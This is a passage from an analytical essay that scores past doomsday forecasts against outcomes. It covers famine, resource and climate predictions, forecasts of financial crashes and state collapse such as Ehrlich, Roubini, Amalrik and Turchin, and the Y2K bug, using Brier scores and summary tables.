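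The prediction failed, although some famines did strike in the 1970s. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths between 1870 and 1970 at about 130 million, an average of 13 million a decade. Far fewer people died of famine in the 1970s. C. P. Snow, who had been certain that nuclear bombs would go off, was more careful about famine. In 1968 he said that "perhaps in ten years" millions of people in poor countries would starve while the rich watched on television. Millions did starve, but the same prediction would have been right in most decades of the previous century.

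The famines that happened also had different causes from the one Ehrlich feared. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government starved its own people. In Bangladesh in 1974, food per person did not drop significantly, according to research described in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then raised prices beyond what the poor could afford.

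Before Ehrlich named a date, William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that by 1975 the hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They proposed triage, and put India in the group that could not be saved and should get no food. Ehrlich endorsed the scheme. The World Peace Foundation lists no great famine in India after the Bengal famine of the 1940s. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice, it might have helped cause one, since the foundation lists an American cut-off of food aid among the causes of the famine in Bangladesh.

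### Ehrlich's defence

Forty years after the book, Ehrlich said in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, had been "more successful than we expected". Population Connection, a campaign group he co-founded, made the stronger claim that the rise in crop yields was "unforeseeable" in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026).

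But Ehrlich knew about the new seeds in 1968. In the book, he called them a hopeful sign and said nobody could yet evaluate their true potential. That uncertainty was a good reason to put a probability on the famines, but he called them inevitable. The mood among experts changed quickly. By June 1970, Time was reporting that delegates to the second World Food Congress had talked less about scarcity than about the problems of plenty.

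Ehrlich also argued that he had issued the warnings to prevent the disaster. Some environmental warnings probably were self-defeating in this way, because they led people to prevent the harm they predicted. Sabin credits scientists' warnings with the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, and warnings by people like Ehrlich with some of the laws that cleaned up American air and water. But this defence doesn't work for the famine forecast. Ehrlich had written that the famines would come whatever people did, and India had imported thousands of tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book came out. The plant breeders and officials who helped prevent famine were also worried about it, but they thought it was preventable.

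In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich argued that acting on a false alarm would do little harm because people would still end up better fed and better housed. Yet he had also called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million people, many of them under pressure. That policy had many causes besides Ehrlich's book, but the sterilisations make it hard to believe that acting on the alarm did little harm.

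Ehrlich kept predicting collapse after being wrong about the 1970s. In a 2011 interview that Sabin quotes, he said that "society as we know it is going to collapse", but this time he gave no date. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), he had earlier said that if he were a gambler he would "take even money" that England would not exist in the year 2000. That implies a probability of at least 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 or worse because England still existed.

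### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich did bet money on one forecast. The economist Julian Simon thought that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more, recycle it and invent substitutes, until it is cheaper than before. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet that they would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. After ten years, Simon would pay any increase in the total price, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease.

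All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, an article by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, puts the real fall in price at 36%. Ehrlich's payment was more than 36% of the original $1,000 because he paid in 1990 dollars. The basket still cost about $1,000 that year, but it would have had to cost about $1,576 to keep up with inflation.

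Dearer tin would not have been a catastrophe, so the bet is a test of the reasoning behind Ehrlich's warnings rather than of the warnings themselves. Several researchers have asked whether Simon just happened to pick a good decade:

- Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tracked the same basket from every possible starting year since 1900. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets and 59% of the bets over 25 years. The actual bet fell in one of his fifteen worst periods.
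- Pooley and Tupy compared metal prices with blue-collar wages instead of consumer prices. Simon then won 54.2% of 110 bets. The original contract was void if the United States was at war when it ended, and leaving out war years raised his share to 69.9%.
- Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data scored each metal separately in each calendar decade, and found that the two men would have split the wins about evenly.
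- Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), looked at what each man could have known in 1980. They concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals and amounts carefully.

The percentages are less informative than they look. Ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine of their years, so 98 of them contain only about ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten could easily be chance. The result also depends heavily on whether material prices are compared with wages or with consumer prices. Wages usually grow faster than consumer prices, so a comparison with wages makes almost any material look more abundant. Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show only how scarce one resource is relative to others, so no version of the bet could measure whether resources as a whole are running out.

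So Simon was probably lucky to win by so much, but prices over a longer period still support him. Ritchie points out that the five metals cost about as much now as they did in 1900, although the world produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If growing demand were exhausting the supply, prices should have risen over that century.

### Oil and Arctic ice

In 2005 Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who believed that oil production was about to peak, made a similar bet with the journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel, and Simmons bet $5,000 that the price would average more than $200 in 2010. Oil passed $140 in the summer of 2008 but crashed with the world economy that autumn. The price averaged about $80 in 2010, which Sabin calculates was a rise of less than 10% after inflation.

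Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist, had measured Arctic sea ice for decades and knew his subject far better than Ehrlich knew farming. In September 2012, after the ice had shrunk to a record low, he told *The Guardian* that the Arctic would be free of ice in late summer by 2015 or 2016. In June 2016 he still thought the ice might well cover less than a million square kilometres that September, which is the usual threshold for "ice-free" because some ice clings to the northern coasts. The minimum that year was about 4.1 million square kilometres.

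Wadhams had assumed that the volume of ice would keep declining at its recent pace until it reached zero. It didn't, partly because thin ice lets more heat escape from the sea in winter and so thickens faster than thick ice. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, judged that the Arctic would probably have at least one practically ice-free September before 2050. Wadhams's prediction counts as failed, but if the IPCC is right, it will eventually count as "late", by perhaps three decades.

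### A list of 79 climate predictions

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Carnegie Mellon researchers David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse that public figures had made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The deadlines for 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020, and they judged all 48 wrong.

The university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports that the 11 predictions from before 2000 put the disaster 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. About 43% of the predictions didn't mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for everyone else. Forecasts that didn't mention it also tended to bring up more results in an internet search.

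The record of 48 failures out of 48 follows partly from the definition of an apocalyptic forecast. Rode and Fischbeck write that such forecasts are "observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. If a list includes only such forecasts, every expired entry will be a failure, so the count is not evidence of good or bad judgment by the forecasters. Smaller catastrophes, such as a famine that kills ten million people, would leave plenty of witnesses, so a list of predictions about them could have included some successes.

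Some entries may also be deadlines for action. The university's summary calls then-Prince Charles a "serial" failed forecaster because he repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if the world did not act, and set a new date when the old one passed. In 2009 he said the world had 100 months left to change its ways. That period ended in 2017, but he had not said the collapse would happen by then, so the statement gets no outcome label. Moving the deadline is a fair reason to distrust his next one, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the harm.

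Rode and Fischbeck conclude from the average horizons that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away, but individual horizons varied widely. At least 37 of the 68 later predictions must have expired by 2020, even if all 11 early ones had, so more than half of the later predictions had horizons of 20 years or less. Some very distant dates must have pulled their average up. With only 11 early predictions, the similarity between the two averages, 22 and 21 years, could be a coincidence.

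The two researchers found their cases through online sources and internet searches, which over-represent predictions that became notorious, including those that political opponents have gathered into lists of failures. This may also affect the result about visibility, because articles mocking a confident prediction that failed add to its search results for years. The bias is less likely to explain the difference between scientists and other speakers, because that difference depends on what people said at the time.

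### What climate models projected

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich declined to guess whether pollution would warm or cool the planet overall, but other scientists were starting to calculate it. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) later compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with measured temperatures up to the end of 2017, as NASA describes.

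A climate projection combines an assumption about how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit with a model of how much the planet warms in response, so it can be wrong about human behaviour or about physics. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections with observations in two ways. Ten matched the observed warming over time, according to Axios' *Climate models got it right on projected temperature changes* (2019). When Hausfather and colleagues instead compared warming per unit of "forcing", the extra energy that the pollution traps, they found that 14 were consistent with observations. They found no general tendency to predict too much or too little warming.

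The NASA scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the second comparison matters. His middle scenario gave about 50% more warming than occurred, mostly because he overestimated methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer, which the ozone treaty later cut. With the actual amounts of pollution, his model gave about the right warming.

One of the earliest projections did best. In 1972 John Sawyer of the British Meteorological Office forecast about 0.6°C of warming by 2000, although the world had not warmed noticeably in the previous thirty years. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, including one of the study's authors, calls his accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

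Later checks have mostly given the same result. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in *Science* that between 63% and 83% of the projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported from 1977 onwards were accurate. The newest models are a partial exception, because several of them simulate faster warming than occurred when given the past century's pollution, so the IPCC relied on them less in its 2021 report.

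The modellers were forecasting gradual warming, so these results don't show that they are better at predicting catastrophes. A gradual rise in temperature follows from fairly well understood physics, whereas a famine or a collapse also depends on how farmers, traders and governments respond. Fischbeck argues that a correct forecast of sea level rise doesn't establish that there will be apocalyptic floods, since people can build defences or move. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing but wrong about how people would respond.

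In 1990 Hansen also bet Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptical scientist, $100 that at least one of the years from 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recounts that 1990 set the record on all three of the measures used. Ellsaesser paid up and said, "I think he lucked out."

The table gives Rode and Fischbeck's 48 expired cases their own verdict, since a total can't show which ones were deadlines for action.

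| Warning or forecast | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddocks, 1967 | Famine beyond America's power to relieve by 1975 | Near certain | Failed |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Flat "going to" | Failed; about 3.8 million died |
| Ehrlich, later editions | The same, in the 1970s and 1980s | Flat "will" | Failed; about 5.4 million died |
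| Ewell, quoted by Ehrlich in 1968 | India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | "I don't see how" | Failed |
| Snow, 1968 | Millions starve in poor countries within ten years | "Perhaps" | Came true |
| Ehrlich, around 1970 | England does not exist in 2000 | "Even money" | Did not happen; Brier score 0.25 at 50% |
| Ehrlich, 1980 | Five metals cost more in real terms by 1990 | A $1,000 bet | Failed; down 36% |
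| Hansen, 1990 | Warmest year on record by the end of 1992 | A $100 bet | Came true |
| Simmons, 2005 | Oil averages over $200 a barrel in 2010 | A $5,000 bet | Failed; about $80 |
| Wadhams, 2012 | Arctic free of summer ice by 2016 | Flat "would" | Failed |
| 48 expired predictions, 1970–2020 | Climate-related apocalypse, various dates | Often no mention of uncertainty | All wrong, according to Rode and Fischbeck |
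| 17 model projections, 1970–2007 | Global temperature up to 2017 | Numerical projections | 10 matched; 14 after correcting for pollution |

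## How did predictions of financial crashes and the collapse of states turn out?

A forecast of a crash can make prices fall if enough investors believe it and sell. A forecast of warming, by contrast, does not change how much heat carbon dioxide traps. Recessions and political upheavals are also fairly common, so someone who keeps predicting them will sometimes be right by chance.

### A depression and a wave of defaults

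Ravi Batra, an economist at Southern Methodist University in Texas, predicted that a depression at least as severe as the one in the 1930s would strike in 1990. His book *The Great Depression of 1990*, which had an introduction by Lester Thurow, dean of MIT's business school, reached the New York Times best-seller list in 1987. He based the prediction on 30-year and 60-year cycles in American slumps since the 1780s, according to Publishers Weekly's *Books by Ravi Batra and Complete Book Reviews*.

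*Review of Ravi Batra, The Great Depression of 1990*, by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (1988), says that he first suspected a hoax and predicts that Batra would become "rich and wrong". Batra's evidence included a chart on which growth in the money supply peaked every third decade, with one exception. Armstrong objected that this made only six cycles, and that a real cycle should also appear in data from other countries and when the decades start in 1965 rather than 1960.

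Batra's prediction failed. A recession did begin in July 1990, but it lasted eight months and cut American output by about 1.4%, whereas output fell by more than a quarter in the early 1930s. He doesn't deserve much credit for naming a year when a mild recession began, because most economists had predicted a recession every year since at least 1984, as the Los Angeles Times' *Entering Another Year--and Still No Recession* (1989) noted.

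Supporters quoted in SMU's *Prophet of Boom (and Bust)* argue that most of the other predictions in Batra's book came true on a different timeline, and that foreign lending delayed the depression by eighteen years, until the slump after 2008. Because of the mistake, journals lost interest in Batra's articles and he missed promotions and pay rises.

Meredith Whitney, a Wall Street analyst, became famous for warning in October 2007 that bank shares would collapse (Sellers, 2010, *Meredith Whitney on her 60 Minute warnings*). In December 2010, she said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that she had no doubt American cities and counties would default on their bonds. She expected "50 to 100 sizeable defaults", worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A trade report, *Multiple Municipal Bond Defaults Predicted*, gave the year as 2011. Joe Mysak of Bloomberg instead guessed that there would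 be 100 to 200 defaults that year, worth perhaps $5 billion or $10 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

The number of defaults is a poor test of who was right, because the total varies widely with what counts as "sizeable." Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later counted 2,521 municipal defaults from 1970 to 2011, about 60 a year, while the rating agency Moody's counted 71 among the borrowers it rated. The dollar figure is a better test, and by that measure Whitney was far off. The largest bankruptcy of 2011, in Jefferson County, Alabama, involved about $4 billion of debt, and reaching $200 billion would have taken fifty bankruptcies of that size. Even Detroit and Puerto Rico, which defaulted later in the decade, together owed bondholders less than $100 billion.

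In July 2011 Whitney said her forecast "was never a precise estimate over a specific period of time". In *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*, Mysak (2011) compared this statement with what she had said on the broadcast. Outsiders also could not check her reasoning because she refused to release the report behind it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

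Her warning may have made defaults slightly more likely by raising borrowing costs. Financial Advisor reported that the safest municipal borrowers paid 5.09% on thirty-year loans in mid-January 2011, up from 3.85% at the start of November, and quoted an investment manager whose "terrified clients" cited her. But the bond market had already been falling for weeks when she spoke in late December.

### Roubini before and after 2008

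Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, made the best-known correct forecast of the 2008 crisis. On 7 September 2006, he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that a fall in housing would spread to the whole American economy. "I see essentially a recession coming by next year," he said, giving it "a very high likelihood", according to the extract in The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*. The recession began in December 2007, the last month within his forecast.

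Twelve American recessions began between 1948 and 2020, about one every six years, so the chance of one starting in any given sixteen months was about one in five. Roubini named the recession's cause correctly, and if by "very high" he meant 80%, his Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.64 for a forecaster who relied on the base rate.

Later accounts made the speech sound more detailed than it was. In a 2009 interview for The Open University, *Prof Nouriel Roubini, Stern School of Business*, he recalled that in 2006 he had expected house prices to fall by at least 20%. In his closing summary at the IMF, he gave no such figure and did not mention a banking collapse. He also said that other countries might avoid outright recession, but many did not. Institutional Economics' *Nouriel Roubini's Secret IMF Speech* reports that the writer Eric Falkenstein looked for the original on Roubini's website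 and found a link to something from 2009.

His later forecasts were less accurate. In 2011 he was among the main promoters of the idea that the United States was about to fall back into recession, according to CEPR (2011), a think tank that criticised him for it. The next American recession came in 2020.

Roubini and Brunello Rosa wrote in Project Syndicate's *The Makings of a 2020 Recession and Financial Crisis* (2018) that by 2020 conditions would be ripe for a financial crisis, followed by a global recession. The first of their ten reasons was that the American government's tax cuts and extra spending would stop boosting growth. A year later, Roubini's *The Anatomy of the Coming Recession* listed three possible triggers, all political. A global recession did begin in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic caused it.

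In September 2022 Roubini predicted an American recession by the end of that year that would be "severe, long, and ugly" and might last through 2023. *Prepare for a ‘long and ugly’ recession, says Dr. Doom* (Bove, 2022) also reports that he thought share prices could fall by 30% to 40%. He had called economists who expected a milder recession "totally delusional". A year later the economy was still growing and share prices had risen by 16% since January. According to *Wall Street’s Dr. Doom is sounding downright sunny* (Daniel, 2023), Roubini conceded that a hard landing now looked unlikely.

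The deadlines for two of Roubini's warnings have not yet passed. In 2020 he said that a new "great depression" would hit the United States during the decade. In November 2026, bankingnews.gr's *Βόμβα από Roubini* (2026) told Greek readers in its headline that 80% of them would be unemployed by 2050 because of AI. BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that American unemployment could reach 80% by 2050 if AI sets off a productivity boom.

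Roubini became widely known because his 2006 warning came true (Fortune, 2024). The tally includes only predictions by people who were already widely known, so it leaves out that success and counts only his later forecasts. People who trusted him in 2022 because he had been right about 2008 were in the same position as those who trusted Whitney in 2010 because of her call on the banks. Research on people who correctly predict one extreme event suggests that this trust is often misplaced.

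### Amalrik and the Soviet collapse

Andrei Amalrik, a dissident historian who had already been exiled to Siberia, smuggled his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* to a London journal, which printed it in late 1969. He had first thought of using 1980, but a friend suggested 1984, the year in the title of George Orwell's novel. Reeve's *New Notes from Underground* summarises the forecast as full-scale guerrilla war with China by 1980 and the collapse of the Russian empire by 1985.

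War with China was a reasonable fear, because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969. Amalrik expected a long war to draw the Soviet army to the Far East. Germany would then reunite, the communist states of eastern Europe would break away, and nationalists in the Soviet republics would pull the union apart. He thought the Soviet system was destroying itself, while many Western observers expected it and the capitalist system to grow more alike.

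The war never happened, and in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited Beijing to repair relations. Amalrik died in a car crash in 1980, before most of his other predictions came true. Communist governments in eastern Europe fell in 1989, Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, seven years after the date in his title.

### Should a late prediction count as a success?

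Amalrik's forecast of Soviet collapse counts as "late" here, by seven years. A scorer in 1986 would have marked it "failed" because the Soviet Union still existed. A "failed" label is therefore provisional for any event that can still happen, and a tally made soon after the deadlines will look worse for the forecasters than one made decades later.

Counting Amalrik's forecast as a success requires a grace period, which every other forecaster must then get too. If everyone got seven extra years, General Minihan's war with China in 2025 and Roubini's recession of 2022 could still come true, and nearly every recession forecast would count as a success. It is fairer to make the grace period proportional to how far ahead the forecast looked. Amalrik looked fifteen years ahead and the Soviet collapse took twenty-two, so he would pass if forecasters could overrun by half. Batra, writing in 1987,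 would have had only until the middle of 1991 and would still fail. But a scorer who chose that allowance after seeing Amalrik's result would be fitting the rule to his case.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving probabilities for several dates. Suppose one forecaster in 1969 gave the Soviet Union a 20% chance of collapse by the end of 1980, 50% by 1985, 70% by 1990 and 85% by 1995. Another, who thought it stable, gave 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Their average Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.21, because the second forecaster was right about three dates and badly wrong about the fourth. If they also gave 90% and 10% for 2000, the averages become 0.16 and 0.33. Under this method, predicting a collapse too early worsens a forecaster's score, but much less than failing to foresee it at all. The choice of dates still affects the scores, so the scorer has to fix them in advance.

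Amalrik's predictions of war with China and of Soviet collapse should be judged separately. The war prediction failed, and the collapse came later than he predicted. Judging them as a single forecast of "collapse through war with China" would count the whole thing as a failure and hide that he was right about something very few people expected.

A forecaster's record is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust their next forecast, so it helps to ask whether the event would have happened without the weakness they described. The Soviet Union might well have survived the 1980s without restless nationalities and a rigid government, so Amalrik had identified a real weakness, though he was wrong about what would trigger the collapse. Roubini and Rosa's warning about 2020 was closer on the date but deserves less credit, because the pandemic would have caused a recession whatever happened to American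 tax cuts. That difference wouldn't have mattered to someone who only wanted to know whether to hold cash in 2020.

### What Todd measured

Emmanuel Todd, a French researcher then in his mid-twenties, avoided Amalrik's problem by giving a wide window. In *La chute finale* (The Final Fall, 1976), he wrote that the Soviet Union would dissolve "in ten, twenty or thirty years". It dissolved fifteen years later, in 1991. The thirty-year window made the forecast less useful, but the claim was still bold because superpowers rarely dissolve.

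Most experts judged the Soviet Union by its economic output and its army, according to Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*. Todd also looked at infant mortality and suicide. Infant deaths fall in nearly every industrial country, so a rise suggests that basic conditions such as medical care or mothers' health are getting worse. The official Soviet rate rose from about 23 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974. The government then stopped publishing it, and *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"*, a contribution to the later debate, treats that decision as revealing.

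Infant mortality may not have been the best measure. Some of the rise probably came from better record-keeping in Central Asia. *Man-made Disaster*, a study of Soviet health, finds that infant mortality was fairly low in the country's last years and that life expectancy at age 15 was a clearer sign of trouble, since it fell further behind western Europe's throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Health became much worse after 1990, yet the new Russian state did not collapse. Bad health was a sign of trouble in the Soviet system, but it can't have been enough to bring a state down.

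Todd, like Roubini with his 2006 warning, became well known largely because his prediction was right. His book is therefore evidence about a method of prediction rather than about how well famous people predict.

### Two predictions of American collapse

Igor Panarin, a former KGB analyst who ran the Russian Foreign Ministry's academy for diplomats, first predicted the break-up of the United States at a conference in Austria in 1998. domain-b's *"End of the US in 2010" predicts Russian diplomat Igor Panarin* reports that the audience cried out when the map on the screen broke into pieces. For most of the next decade, few people took him seriously. The financial crisis then brought him invitations from Russian state media, according to a Wall Street Journal profile excerpted in lonestarbear's *As if Things Weren't Bad Enough, Russian Professor Predicts End of U.S* (2008).

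Panarin expected immigration, economic decline and moral decay to cause a civil war in the United States in late 2009, and the country to split in the middle of 2010. Capital Research Center's *Gloom and Doom from Russia* (2008) quotes his odds as "55-45%". His forecast has a Brier score of 0.30, where lower is better, which is close to the 0.25 for a coin toss. But anyone who gave the break-up a one-in-a-thousand chance would have scored almost zero, so a single Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of an ordinary observer's forecast.

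According to The Independent, Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace studies, predicted in 2000 that American global power would collapse by 2025, and during George W. Bush's presidency he moved the date up to 2020. He told Democracy Now! that the empire "cannot last longer than 'til about 2020." He meant the end of American dominance abroad, which he thought might help the republic at home. His 2009 book lists fifteen contradictions that he expected to reinforce one another.

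At the end of both 2020 and 2025, the United States still had troops in dozens of countries, led NATO and issued the world's main reserve currency. Galtung set no threshold for the end of an empire, but on any ordinary reading his prediction failed. In favour of his approach, he said he had used it in 1980 to predict that the Soviet empire would crack at the Berlin Wall within ten years.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

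Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to studying historical cycles, made a milder prediction in a short letter to *Nature* in early 2010. He thought "growing instability" was likely in the United States and western Europe over the following ten years. He pointed to spikes of American unrest around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and wrote that another could be due around 2020. Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago* quotes the letter at length.

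Turchin's model does not count riots. It measures the pressures that are supposed to lead to them and multiplies three quantities to get a "political stress indicator":

- **Mass mobilisation potential** rises when wages fall relative to output per person, when more people live in cities, and when more of the population is in its twenties.
- **Elite mobilisation potential** rises when more people compete for a limited number of top incomes and government posts.
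- **State fiscal distress** is government debt relative to the size of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Because the three components are multiplied, moderate changes in each can produce a large rise in stress. If relative wages fall by a fifth, debt rises from 60% to 100% of the economy and distrust rises from 60% to 80%, stress nearly triples even if nothing else changes. Low wages also raise stress in a second way, since in the model the money that workers don't receive goes to the elite and enlarges it.

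*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked the prediction against an archive of political events up to 2018. Riots and anti-government demonstrations in the United States each became about ten times as frequent after 2010. The same happened in Britain, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s. The data end before the pandemic and before the protests that made Turchin famous, which followed the police killing of George Floyd.

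The result supports the forecast, but the test was easy. Turchin was checking his own prediction, which set no threshold for "growing". Unrest was also very low in 2010, so a rise was more likely than a further fall, and even a tenfold increase from a few events a year leaves the total small. On the other hand, the trend had been downward for decades, and Steven Pinker was about to publish the first of his books on the decline of violence. Turchin and Korotayev say the decade proved Pinker wrong, but only about collective violence within countries.

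It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the model. Turchin (2020), in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, says the model was fully developed by early 2010, but he published the details later, and the stress curve in the retrospective uses data up to 2011. Turchin and Korotayev warn against counting the years since the last outbreak and say the model left out the fifty-year cycle, yet the *Nature* letter used that cycle to arrive at 2020. The evidence for the cycle is three evenly spaced peaks, even fewer than Batra's six, and the peak expected around 1820 is missing.

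The sociologist William Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies*, thinks Turchin "lucked out". He points out that the country was already dividing after the 2008 crisis, and that Turchin's theory adds little to what economists had found about stagnant wages and growing fortunes. He also objects that Turchin's later book makes upheaval depend on enough radicals and enough organisation, which is nearly circular. That criticism of the book is fair, but Turchin did specify a direction and a decade in his 2010 letter, so that prediction could have been wrong.

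The table marks the three forecasters who became widely known because their predictions came true.

| Warning | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalrik, 1969 | War between the Soviet Union and China by 1980 | Expected, with admissions of possible error | Failed |
| Amalrik, 1969 | Soviet collapse by 1984 | The same | Late by seven years |
| Todd, 1976 | Soviet dissolution within thirty years | Flat "will" | Came true after fifteen years; famous afterwards |
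| Batra, 1987 | Depression as severe as the 1930s in 1990 | Near certain | Failed; a mild recession |
| Roubini, 2006 | American recession by the end of 2007 | "Very high likelihood" | Came true; famous afterwards |
| Panarin, 1998 and 2008 | The United States breaks up in 2010 | 55% | Did not happen; Brier score 0.30 |
| Galtung, 2009 | End of the American empire by about 2020 | "Cannot last longer" | Failed |
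| Turchin, 2010 | Growing instability in the West by 2020 | "Likely" | Came true, with no threshold; famous afterwards |
| Whitney, 2010 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in municipal defaults in 2011 | No doubt | Failed |
| Roubini and Rosa, 2018 | Conditions ripe for a financial crisis by 2020, then global recession | Flat "will" | Partly true; a pandemic caused the recession |
| Roubini, 2020 | New "great depression" in the 2020s | A warning | Still open |
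| Roubini, 2022 | Severe American recession from the end of 2022 | "Mission impossible" to avoid | Failed |
| Roubini, 2026 | 80% American unemployment by 2050, if AI brings a productivity boom | "Could" | Still open |

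## How did predictions of technological disasters and epidemics turn out?

Unlike a recession or the collapse of a state, the year 2000 (Y2K) computer bug had a date that programmers had known for decades, so people disagreed only about how many computers would fail and how much harm the failures would do. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before the deadline. Little happened, which could mean either that the warnings were wrong or that people acted on them in time.

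### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits. A program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year then gives the right age in 1999 for a child born in 1995 (99 − 95 = 4), but not in 2000 (00 − 95 = −95). *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that in 2000, payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and withheld a family subsidy from their parents. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug.

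Programs that compare dates fail too. They could read a bank card that expires in "00" as having expired in 1900, so some errors appeared years before 2000. Programmers could widen every stored year to four digits. A cheaper fix was to have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other years as the 1900s. People worried more about the chips built into lifts, pipelines and power stations. There were billions of them, nobody had a full list, and engineers often had to replace a chip to fix it.

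In July 1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities firm, put the chance that the year-2000 computer bug would cause a severe global recession at 70%. According to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998), he thought the recession might be worse than that of 1973–74 and American output could fall by 5% over one or two years, beginning in late 1999. In one of his scenarios, the recession could start before any computers failed, because banks would stop lending to borrowers whose computers might fail.

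Ed Yourdon, a software consultant and the author of *Time Bomb 2000*, predicted in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut in January 2000" and that the American government would fail on the first day of 2000, according to the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Yourdon had already moved to rural New Mexico. He softened his view in October 1999. He also forecast a year of disruption followed by a decade of depression, according to *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000).

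Officials were less certain, and they grew calmer as 2000 approached. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the Y2K bug, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). By November 1999 the US Commerce Department expected no more than a "transient effect" on growth, according to Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999).

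The Commerce Department was right. The American economy grew by more than 4% in 1999, and Alan Greenspan told Congress in February 2000 that he saw little evidence of a slowdown (*The Federal Reserve's Semiannual Report on the Economy and Monetary Policy*, 2000). The next recession began in March 2001 and was mild. Yourdon's predictions were completely wrong. Yardeni's 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, whereas a 20% forecast would have scored 0.04.

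Some computers did fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of incidents, most of them brief. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and in the Russian Far East, a boiler pump failure cut off heating for 8,900 people. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a faulty repair. He also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, but the Senate committee describes the incidents in Spain as faults in non-critical computers.

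In one of the most serious errors, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further testing. Nobody discovered the mistake until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

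In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines a medieval town that hires rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders ask what they paid for. The preventers can't cite the absence of rats as proof that they helped, because a town that was never in danger would also have had no rats.

A warning counts as a self-defeating prediction if it passes three tests:

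- People intervened because of the warning.
- The intervention was large enough to remove the danger.
- Similar places without the intervention fared worse.

The Y2K repairs easily pass the first test and probably the second. Brown and Campbell estimate that American companies and agencies spent about $100 billion on them, or $365 per resident. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas concedes that the evidence for them is poor.

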